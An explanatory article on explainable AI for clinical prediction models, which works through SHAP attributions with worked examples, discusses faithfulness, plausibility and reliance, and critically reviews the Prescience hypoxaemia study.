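# Explainable AI in high-stakes medicine: clinical prediction models and post-hoc attribution methods

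## What does it mean to explain a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's data into a risk estimate or a diagnosis. Doctors have used simple ones for decades. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, for example, estimates the chance of heart complications after surgery by counting how many of six risk factors a patient has, such as a history of heart failure. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to many past cases, has produced models that use far more data and often predict better. Many of these are black-box models, meaning that a person cannot follow how they get from the data to the output.

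Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make prediction models understandable. In medicine, it most often produces attributions, which give each input factor or image region a share of the model's output. A large share of these attributions come from two methods, SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, and researchers apply it mostly to patient records. Grad-CAM colours in the parts of an image that support a diagnosis, using a neural network's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network. One typical system warns anaesthetists during surgery of an approaching drop in blood oxygen and lists the factors behind each warning.

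### Models for records and models for images

Hospitals keep much of their patient data in tables, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results and drug doses. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies of models that predict how patients fare after surgery, and 178 of those studies used tabular data. Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice for such data, and XGBoost, a popular program for building them, appears in 64 of the 190 studies. A decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 70 or has a creatinine above a certain level, and attaches a prediction to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person could read any one of the trees,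 but nobody can hold several hundred in mind at once, so the combined model is a black box.

Models that interpret X-rays, scans and photographs have usually been convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes many small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns and finally into a score for each diagnosis. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, often millions of them, until the scores match the labels that doctors gave to past images, but no individual number has a medical meaning.

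The form of an attribution depends on the model's input. For a patient record, it can be a list of named factors, such as creatinine level, whose values a doctor knows how to interpret. A single pixel has no such meaning on its own, so an attribution for an image is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. The viewer still has to work out what in the coloured region mattered.

### What AUC measures and what it leaves out

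Researchers usually report a model's performance as its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Suppose five people have an operation. The two who go on to have a complication had predicted risks of 80% and 30%, and the three who recover well had predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a patient who had the complication with one who did not. The model orders five of these pairs correctly and gets one wrong, because it ranks the 30% patient below the 50% patient. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

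AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving all five risks would leave it at 0.83, but a doctor who acts at a threshold of 40% would then treat one patient instead of two. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, is a separate property that only 39 of the 190 surgical studies reported. AUC can also make a model look better than it is when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have the event, and an alarm flags 8 of them along with a tenth of the other 990. The model behind it could easily have an AUC of 0.9, yet 99 of its 107 alarms would be false.

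AUC also doesn't measure how a model reaches its answers. A model can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid medical link to it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, so many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain, and models have learned to respond to the drain. Such a model does well on old images but fails on patients who haven't been treated yet, who need it most. Detecting shortcuts like this is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

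### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read how it reaches its output. A short points score is interpretable, and so is a decision tree with a few branches. The account of the model and the model are then the same thing, and the account cannot be wrong about it. (Size still matters. A points score with 400 items would defeat most readers.)

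The other way is to train a black-box model and then use a separate procedure to explain its output, which is called post-hoc explanation. SHAP and Grad-CAM both work this way, although Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, while SHAP in its general form requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it may not match what the model does.

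Researchers use the vocabulary of explanation loosely. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that writers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" interchangeably. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) found studies that called a deep neural network "transparent" because it came with heatmaps. A hospital that buys a "transparent" system on that basis is still buying a black-box model, with heatmaps added.

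Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many patients. In a model that predicts death from sepsis in intensive care, age may affect the output most across thousands of patients. For a particular 35-year-old, nearly all of a high score may come from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A doctor who had only the global ranking would be misled about why that patient's score was high. Researchers can average local SHAP values over a whole cohort to get a global ranking, and many publish only that ranking. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found 64 studies with some form of explanation. These studies used SHAP most often and usually reported a global ranking with no patient-level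 interpretation.

Four reviews from 2026 suggest that most published models still come with no explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in 40 of 213 studies. Dong and colleagues found them in 56 of 190, but their search ended in June 2023, so the share may have risen since. The shares were slightly higher in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (22 studies, about a third of the total) and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (47 of 127), which covers photographs of the mouth. Among studies that included an explanation, the choice of method depended largely on the type of data. SHAP appears in 26 of the 56 surgical studies reviewed by Dong and colleagues and 21 of the 22 lifestyle studies, while Grad-CAM appears in 31 of the 47 oral cancer studies. In *Explainable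 artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of any method.

Interpretable models are much rarer than post-hoc methods. Of the 371 explainable cancer-imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues collected, 305 used only post-hoc methods and 21 used only interpretable models. These figures describe research papers and are a poor guide to what hospitals use, since only 45 of the 371 studies reported connecting the model to a decision support system.

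### Who the explanation is for

A clinician who must decide now whether to act on a model's output for her patient wants to know whether the model has picked up something she missed or lacks information she has. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on earlier interviews in which clinicians asked for the variables behind a prediction, both for the individual patient and in general. One intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". The interviewees also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, though a computer scientist might not.

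Developers want to find faults and fix them. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, points out that a good explanation for a developer is causal. If a model does badly for one group of patients because the training data contained too few of them, the developer can collect more data from that group. A clinician who learns the same fact cannot retrain the model and can only use its output or set it aside.

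Auditors and regulators check how a system behaves across hospitals and patient groups and compare it with rival products, so a single persuasive heatmap is almost useless to them. Lago and colleagues instead propose a standard scorecard for explanation methods that describes each method and reports its known failures and measured quality.

Patients may want reasons in ordinary language, and perhaps grounds for challenging a decision. Innani and colleagues use "contestability" to mean the ability of patients and pathologists to inspect, challenge or appeal an output. A chart of twenty factors labelled with their database names does little to help such patients. Telling them what would have had to be different for the model to predict a lower risk might help more, as long as nobody mistakes this for medical advice.

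An explanation that serves one of these people can fail another. If a developer runs the pneumothorax model on a thousand X-rays and the heatmaps repeatedly highlight chest drains, she has found a serious fault. A radiologist who sees one of those heatmaps learns to disregard that output, but the heatmap doesn't help her decide whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Whether a model is explainable therefore depends on who needs the explanation and what they need it for.

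### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Some writers, including Lago and colleagues, call this fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful.

In the case of the drain shortcut, suppose the model's score for a new X-ray comes from the drain, but the heatmap highlights a broad patch over the collapsed lung, which the drain crosses. A radiologist who sees the collapse under the patch would conclude that the model detected it. This heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, because it highlights lung tissue that had no effect on the score. A heatmap that marked only the drain would be faithful, but the radiologist would find it absurd.

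Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying of the two, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly argues that such an explanation may deceive users into believing that the model follows a rationale that it does not.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers can ask clinicians or measure how much a heatmap overlaps with the region an expert outlined. Neither method works for faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness because people do not know what goes on inside the model. The test has to involve the model itself, for example by blanking out the drain to see whether the score falls,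 then doing the same with the lung.

Researchers seldom run these tests. Of the 371 cancer-imaging studies, 178 reported no validation of their explanations. Of the 193 that reported some, 104 relied on experts or users, 10 used quantitative metrics, and most of the rest used a mixture. Expert approval is evidence that an explanation is plausible, and perhaps useful, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

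The order of testing can matter. Lago and colleagues recommend assessing plausibility before faithfulness, because an implausible explanation may offer little insight even if it reflects the model well. This order is reasonable for a display that clinicians will use at the bedside, but it seems backwards for a developer looking for shortcuts. The heatmap that marks the drain, which she most needs to see, would fail at the plausibility stage. They also advise evaluating the two properties independently, which is the safer rule.

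### Trust and reliance

Explanations are supposed to affect what people do, and papers on the subject most often use the word "trust". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust from reliance, which the word "trust" tends to blur. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far a person's decision moves towards the model's advice. If an anaesthetist puts a risk at 10%, sees the model's figure of 40% and revises hers to 25%, she has moved halfway. She might do so despite distrusting the system, because she has no time to check, while a colleague who professes great confidence in it might not revise an estimate at all.

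Relying on a model is appropriate when it judges the case better than the clinician would. With yes-or-no advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Reliance on risk estimates is harder to assess. A patient with a true risk of 40% will probably not have the predicted event, so it takes many cases, not one outcome, to show whether the model or the clinician judged better.

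Suppose a clinician working alone gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right and a model gets 90 right. If she accepts every model output, she also gets 90 right, but she repeats all ten of the model's errors. If she could correct four of those errors while still accepting all the correct outputs, she would get 94 right. Helping her do this is a large part of what advocates hope explanations will achieve, and a questionnaire about trust cannot measure whether they do.

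Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Durak and colleagues warn that a visually persuasive explanation may strengthen it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount good advice because a machine produced it. Few studies measure these effects in the people who would use medical models. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments across all fields that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them recruited novices.

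## How does SHAP divide a risk score among patient factors?

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come in. An employee's contribution is hard to isolate because, for example, a salesperson adds little when nobody has made anything to sell. Shapley's solution is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time and credit each with the change in profit when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

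Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP applies Shapley's rule with the patient's factors in place of the employees and the model's output in place of the profit. Three earlier methods had also applied the rule to models. Lundberg and Lee showed that these three and three others all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per factor, and that only Shapley's rule gives those numbers a particular set of desirable properties.

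### Adding the factors in every order

Suppose a model predicts the risk that an anaesthetised patient's blood oxygen will soon fall. The patient has a high body mass index (BMI), and the ventilator is delivering a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath). The model predicts a risk of 2% with neither factor, 5% with low tidal volume only, 4% with high BMI only, and 11% with both. SHAP divides the increase from 2% to 11%, which is 9 percentage points, between the two factors.

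| Order | Tidal volume adds | BMI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume first | 3 points (2% to 5%) | 6 points (5% to 11%) |
| BMI first | 7 points (4% to 11%) | 2 points (2% to 4%) |
| Average | 5 points | 4 points |

The two shares add up to 9 points, as they should. Alone, the factors add only 3 and 2 points. The other 4 arise only when both are present, and Shapley's rule splits them equally. Someone who sees only "tidal volume 5, BMI 4" cannot tell that the factors interact. If the anaesthetist corrected the ventilator setting, the model's prediction would drop by 7 points, from 11% to 4%, rather than by the 5 points attributed to tidal volume.

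*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of SHAP that reports interactions separately. In this example, it would give 3 points to tidal volume, 2 to BMI and 4 to the combination. But twenty factors form 190 pairs, far too many for a bedside display.

### The formula and its properties

The general formula for the share of factor *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

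Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, *S* is any group of factors that doesn't include *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the factors in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Three factors have six orderings. Factor *i* comes first in two of them, so the empty group has a weight of 2/6. It comes last in two more, so the group of both other factors also has a weight of 2/6. In the remaining two it comes second, once after each of the other factors, so each of those factors alone has a weight of 1/6.

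Shapley derived the rule from requirements that a fair division should meet:

- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a factor that never changes the output gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two models' outputs, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference between the starting value and the prediction.

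No other rule meets all four. (Lundberg and Lee call efficiency "local accuracy".) Symmetry and the null-player property are hard to object to. It is less obvious that an explanation needs additivity, but it is convenient for boosted trees because software can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule using another property, consistency, which requires that a factor's share not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more to every group. Lundberg and colleagues found that an older method for trees fails this test because it uses only the order in which the questions appear on the patient's path through the tree. Using a single order can greatly distort the result. In the oxygen example, BMI looks twice as important as tidal volume when tidal volume comes first, but less than a third as important when BMI comes first.

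### Why the answer depends on the reference group

These properties determine how to divide the difference between two risks, but not which two risks to compare. The starting risk of 2% came from comparing the patient with people who have neither factor. Suppose the anaesthetist works on weight-loss operations and instead compares her patient with other obese patients on normal ventilation. The starting risk is now 4%, which leaves 7 points to divide. The patient's BMI is no different from the reference group's, so BMI adds nothing in either order and gets 0 points, while tidal volume gets all 7.

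The model and the patient are unchanged, but a factor that had 4 of the 9 points is no longer listed. Both answers are correct. The first explains why this patient is at higher risk than someone with neither factor, and the second why she is at higher risk than other obese patients.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found the same effect in a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years. They explained its output for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex had large shares. When they compared him only with older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his level of physical activity mattered much more. An epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with a population that includes many younger people and women. Chen and colleagues recommend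 forming reference groups by characteristics that patients generally cannot change, such as age and sex. This reduces the shares of those characteristics and makes the others more prominent.

Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that people seeking an explanation should choose the reference group deliberately instead of leaving it as a software setting. They also warn that averaging a factor's share over a mixed group can mislead. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of day had an average share of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest share in over 60% of the comparisons with individual records. It raised the prediction relative to some records and lowered it relative to others, so its effects nearly cancelled out in the average. A laboratory value in a medical model could look unimportant for the same reason.

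### Leaving out a factor when the model needs every input

The formula requires the model's output when some factors are unknown, but most models cannot run if a value such as BMI is missing. SHAP software therefore has to fill in a value.

A single stand-in value is the simplest choice, but it can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a small model that uses height, weight and sex, with zero as the stand-in for each. A man's sex gets no share of his prediction if the model codes men as 0, but gets a share of −10 if an otherwise identical model codes men as 1. Using an average value avoids this problem, but the average of a yes-or-no factor falls between yes and no, a value no patient has.

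Software more often takes values from real patients. To find the output for tidal volume alone, it keeps this patient's tidal volume, copies the BMI of a reference patient and runs the model. It repeats this with, say, 100 reference patients and averages the outputs. A sample of that size can be too small. When Merrick and Taly used 100 reference records for the bicycle model, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's share ran from −36 to 15, so they could not even tell whether the share was positive.

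Borrowing values also creates patients who could not exist, such as one with her own height and weight but somebody else's BMI. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the model's outputs for such combinations can distort the attribution. Borrowing only from patients who resemble her on the factors that aren't being replaced keeps the combinations realistic, but few patients in any dataset will match on several factors, so the averages are hard to estimate. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with matched values but suggested unmatched ones as a practical approximation. Both versions are now called SHAP, and they can divide the score differently when factors are correlated.

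### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation for two factors requires only four outputs. Twenty factors form just over a million combinations, so using 100 reference patients for each combination would take about 105 million model runs to explain one prediction.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside SHAP itself, runs the model on a random sample of the combinations. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which factors are present, and the coefficients are the shares. For this to reproduce Shapley's rule, a combination of *s* factors out of *n* must have the weight:

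$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The bracketed term is the number of combinations of that size. Combinations with very few or nearly all factors have the largest weights. The weight is infinite when no factors or all factors are present, so the regression must match the starting value and the final prediction exactly.

The oxygen example shows why this works. The two coefficients must add up to 9. Coefficients of 3 and 2 would fit the single-factor predictions of 5% and 4% exactly, but their sum is 4 points too low. Both single-factor combinations have the same weight, so adding 2 points to each coefficient minimizes the squared error. The resulting coefficients, 5 and 4, match the averages over orders.

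KernelSHAP works with any model, but it is slow, and its random sampling means that two runs on the same patient can give different shares. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in *Explainable AI for Trees* (journal version 2020), avoids sampling for models built from decision trees. A tree with four levels of questions uses at most four factors to reach any one prediction, so most combinations of the other factors make no difference there. TreeSHAP goes through each tree and tracks the proportion of combinations that would reach each final group. For *T* trees with *L* final groups each and a depth of *D*, the number of steps grows as *TLD*². Direct calculation with *M* factors grows as *TLM*2<sup>*M*</sup>. For 500 trees with 16 final groups each, a depth of four and 20 factors, TreeSHAP takes roughly 128,000 steps instead of 168 billion.

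When standard TreeSHAP reaches a question about a factor it has left out, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training patients who took each. If 300 of 1,000 training patients had a BMI over 35, the "yes" branch counts for 30% of the result. Chen and colleagues describe this method as a biased estimate of the model's average output for matching patients. Another version fills in the missing values from reference patients, as KernelSHAP does. TreeSHAP is exact in the sense that it has no sampling noise, but its shares still depend on how it leaves factors out.

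The gain in speed makes it practical to explain every patient in a dataset, which a global ranking requires. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce precise explanations for their experiments on a kidney disease dataset with 333 factors and 10,745 patient visits.

*Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease* (Guillén and Frias-Martinez, 2026) applied SHAP to four models that diagnose cognitive impairment and four that predict a person's condition four years later. The data came from a US register of 53,318 people. Ratings of memory, judgment, orientation and attention dominated the attributions in both groups of models. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since doctors assess the same abilities when they diagnose dementia.

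### Log-odds and multipliers

Percentage points are easy to read, but they compress differences near 0% and 100%. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two overlapping pieces of evidence support a prediction, and removing one lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. The odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, fall much further, from about 90 to about 16. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, falls from 4.5 to 2.8, which makes the loss of evidence visible.

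Log-odds also suit the way many clinical models work. A boosted-tree model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome usually adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds, then converts the total to a probability. TreeSHAP can therefore add up its shares tree by tree in log-odds, but it has no equally simple way to carry them through the conversion to a probability. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of deaths from pneumonia in Chile, explains that the base value plus all the SHAP values gives the patient's log-odds, which a standard formula converts to a probability of death.

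Few clinicians think in log-odds, but taking the exponential of each share turns it into a multiplier on the odds, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Repeating the oxygen example in log-odds gives tidal volume a share of 1.02 and BMI a share of 0.78, or multipliers of about 2.8 and 2.2. The starting risk of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204. Multiplying by both gives odds of 0.124, which is a risk of 11%. Factors that lower the prediction have multipliers below 1.

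The interaction between the factors almost disappears on this scale. Low tidal volume multiplies the odds by 2.6 when BMI is normal and by 3.0 when BMI is high, whereas its effect in percentage points rises from 3 to 7. An attribution thus depends on the scale as well as the reference group, and a paper should state both.

Multipliers can also be misread, because they apply to odds, which are close to the risk only when the risk is low. Tripling the odds raises a 2% risk to almost 6%, but a 50% risk only to 75%. The starting value can be misread as well, because averaging log-odds does not give the average risk. Two reference patients with risks of 1% and 50% have an average risk of 25.5%, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of about 9%. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a study of kidney injury caused by sepsis, reports its SHAP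 values in log-odds but labels the starting value "mean predicted risk".

### LIME, the main rival

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), slightly before SHAP appeared. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around a single case. It creates many altered versions of the case, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a short linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The coefficients are the explanation. In their illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache supported a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The method relies on the black-box model behaving roughly linearly near the patient, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where it doesn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation.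 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random alterations also make the result uncertain. KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's original weights, which its designers chose by judgment, do not reproduce Shapley's rule, so its coefficients may fail to add up to the prediction or may violate consistency. A review cited by Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, found SHAP in 21.9% of studies of heart tracings and LIME in 9.4%.

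## What did the hypoxaemia study show?

Prescience is a system that predicts hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, during surgery and lists the factors behind each prediction. A sensor on the patient's finger already shows the anaesthetist when oxygen has fallen, but a warning a few minutes earlier might let her prevent the fall. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described the system in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, a 2017 preprint that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in revised form in October 2018. The team included explanations because anaesthetists had said that a prediction alone did not satisfy them and that they wanted to know why, according to the senior author, Su-In Lee, in a University of Washington press release (2018).

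### Data and model

The team used records of 53,126 procedures performed at two Seattle hospitals between May 2012 and June 2014. The records contain minute-by-minute readings from monitors and ventilators, drug doses, laboratory results, free-text notes, and basic facts such as age and weight. They excluded a few kinds of operation, such as heart bypasses, in which the readings can change for reasons unrelated to the patient's physiology. They defined hypoxaemia as a blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower, which lies between the World Health Organization's thresholds for intervention (below 94%) and for an emergency (below 90%).

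At the start of surgery, Prescience uses 3,797 inputs to estimate the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the procedure. During surgery, it uses 3,905 inputs to estimate the risk in the next five minutes. Many of these inputs are running averages that give more weight to recent readings, because a boosted-tree model needs a fixed-length list of numbers rather than a stream of readings.

Both models are gradient-boosted trees. The five-minute model, which has 1,242 trees and was trained on about 8 million time points, clearly outperformed a linear model. The start-of-surgery model was trained on only about 42,000 procedures and was barely better than a linear one. The case for using a black-box model, and so for needing post-hoc explanations, is therefore much stronger for the five-minute task.

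### Reading the display

Prescience calculates Shapley values in log-odds and displays them as multipliers on the odds. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old liver cancer patient with a BMI of 34. Four multipliers make up the prediction:

| Factor | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Other factors | 1.2 |
| Normal pulse | 0.75 |
| Low tidal volume | 1.4 |
| High BMI | 1.9 |
| Product | about 2.4 |

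The patient's odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are therefore about 2.4 times the usual odds. On the screen, purple marks factors that raise the risk and green marks those that lower it. BMI has the largest multiplier, but nobody can change it during an operation. An anaesthetist can often change the tidal volume, so that line is the most likely to affect what she does. The "other factors" line combines dozens of smaller contributions that don't fit on the short display.

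Even when the odds of hypoxaemia are multiplied by 2.4, the risk over the next five minutes is still low. In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017), from the same group, found that hypoxaemia followed within five minutes at only 1.7% of the time points they tested. If that is the usual risk, multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises it to about 4%, or 1 in 25 patients.

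Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether the explanations matched the model. They replaced one factor at a time with values from other patients, measured how much the output changed, and compared this with the factor's Shapley value. The two agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear match) and a little less closely for the oxygen setting (0.81). The check does test faithfulness, but it isn't very demanding, because the Shapley values also come from substituting other patients' values. If the substitutions create unrealistic patients, both measures are affected.

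### The test with five anaesthetists

To test whether Prescience helped doctors, the team used a website to replay recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists. The test had 198 tasks set at the start of surgery and 523 set during it. For each task, the doctor looked at the recorded data and moved a slider to show how the patient's risk compared with a normal risk, for example 3.4 times as high.

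The team divided the tasks into two halves. Three of the doctors had Prescience's help on the first half only, and the other two had it on the second half only. Each doctor thus worked both with and without help but never saw the same task twice, and both halves contributed to both conditions. The AUCs were:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start of surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
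| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

These are large gains. The university's press release describes them as improvements of "16 percent" and "12 percent", but they are differences in AUC.

### What the test could not show

The assisted doctors always saw the prediction and the explanation together, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the explanation. The prediction could account for all of it, since a doctor who ignored the list of factors and copied Prescience's number onto the slider would have had an AUC of 0.81 on the five-minute task, higher than the assisted doctors' AUC.

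The assisted doctors did worse than the model, which is a problem for the idea that explanations help people decide when to overrule it. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The result might be different in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist can examine the patient and talk to the surgeon. In the study, the doctors used a website and had only the recorded data, nearly all of which the model also had.

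Five doctors is also a very small sample. Lundberg and colleagues calculated their P-values by resampling the time points, which shows that the gain would probably hold for other cases judged by the same five doctors but provides little evidence about other anaesthetists. Those five may not have been typical. The journal version credits five co-authors with having "performed the web-based anaesthesiologist experiments", which suggests that the doctors tested were members of the research team.

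Hypoxaemia was much more common in the test than in practice. It occurred in about half of the procedures in the first task and at about a third of the time points in the second. When events are rarer, a larger share of warnings are false. If an assisted doctor anticipated 30% of events and gave a false warning at 5% of the other time points, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.78, three out of four of her warnings would be right in the second task, but fewer than one in ten would be right if events occurred at 1.7% of time points.

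The choice of cases also affects the comparison with doctors. A time point counted as an event only if oxygen had been at 95% or more for ten minutes and then dropped to the hypoxaemic range within five. It counted as a non-event only if oxygen stayed at 95% or more for the ten minutes before and the ten minutes after. The test therefore left out patients who dipped to 93% and recovered, a likely source of false alarms in practice. However, the press release says the team deliberately chose events that were hard to foresee, and the cases do seem to have been hard overall. A model by Erion and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87 on a million ordinary time points but only 0.73 on the 523 used to test the doctors.

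### The estimate of 2.4 million events a year

Lundberg and colleagues claim that Prescience could double the share of hypoxaemic events that doctors anticipate, from 15% to 30%. They calculate that doctors could anticipate 2.4 million more events a year across 30 million operations in the United States. These figures imply about 16 million events a year, or roughly one for every two operations.

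The 15% is an assumption. The 30% appears to be the share that assisted doctors would catch at the same rate of false warnings, judging by their performance in the test. The estimate applies the results of five people looking at selected recordings from two hospitals to every operation in the country. It also assumes that a busy anaesthetist would read and respond to the display as carefully as someone sitting at a computer with nothing else to do. It may give a rough idea of what is possible if the test results hold in real operations, but it isn't a forecast.

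The study also could not test whether anticipating hypoxaemia helps doctors prevent it, because all of the operations were already over. The preprint argues that a large portion of the events may be preventable, because 20% of the model's risk prediction depends on drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. But an attribution describes the model, not the causes of hypoxaemia, so the 20% share does not mean that changing those settings would prevent 20% of events, or any particular number. The journal version makes the weaker claim that a large portion of the events "may benefit from early intervention", but the press release issued with it says that Prescience could help doctors "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases a year.

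### What the explanations revealed about the model

The team averaged the attributions over many patients to rank the factors, then compared the results with a survey of four anaesthetists. The two rankings were broadly similar, but the doctors ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the factors to consider before surgery. Neither was important in the model, because the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured them poorly. A doctor who saw no mention of asthma on the display could wrongly conclude that it made no difference to her patient.

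The start-of-surgery model also relied heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One of them is a major trauma centre, and trauma patients are more prone to hypoxaemia, so the hospital is a crude measure of how badly injured a patient is likely to be. That measure would be useless at a third hospital, and misleading for a patient having a minor planned operation at the trauma centre. The hospital hardly mattered in the five-minute model, presumably because the live readings already reflected the patient's condition. The explanations gave the developers a good reason to be cautious about using the start-of-surgery model elsewhere.

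The results for oxygen settings are harder to interpret. The team plotted how the predicted five-minute risk changed as they varied the concentration of oxygen in the air supplied to the patient and kept the other inputs fixed. The risk was higher when the concentration was below 40%, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the routine practice of keeping it near 30% may be harmful. But the risk also rose at high concentrations, which they say could be due to confounding, since the data may not fully capture how sick the patients were. Doctors tend to give more oxygen to patients who are already doing badly, which would make high settings look dangerous even if they help.

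This caution should apply to both ends of the curve. Patients on low settings also differ from other patients in ways that the records may not capture, and this confounding remains even when a result fits medical expectations. A plot of this model's behaviour can at most suggest that it is worth running a randomised trial to find out whether 30% oxygen is harmful.

The anaesthetist's own actions create a related problem. If she prevents hypoxaemia, the case is recorded as a non-event, so the model can learn to give a low risk to patients who are safe only because doctors usually step in. Lundberg and colleagues recognise this and say that Prescience predicts what will happen under standard care, not what will happen if nobody acts. They argue that explanations would help doctors notice when a prediction depends on their own actions, which is a reasonable hope, but they did not test it.

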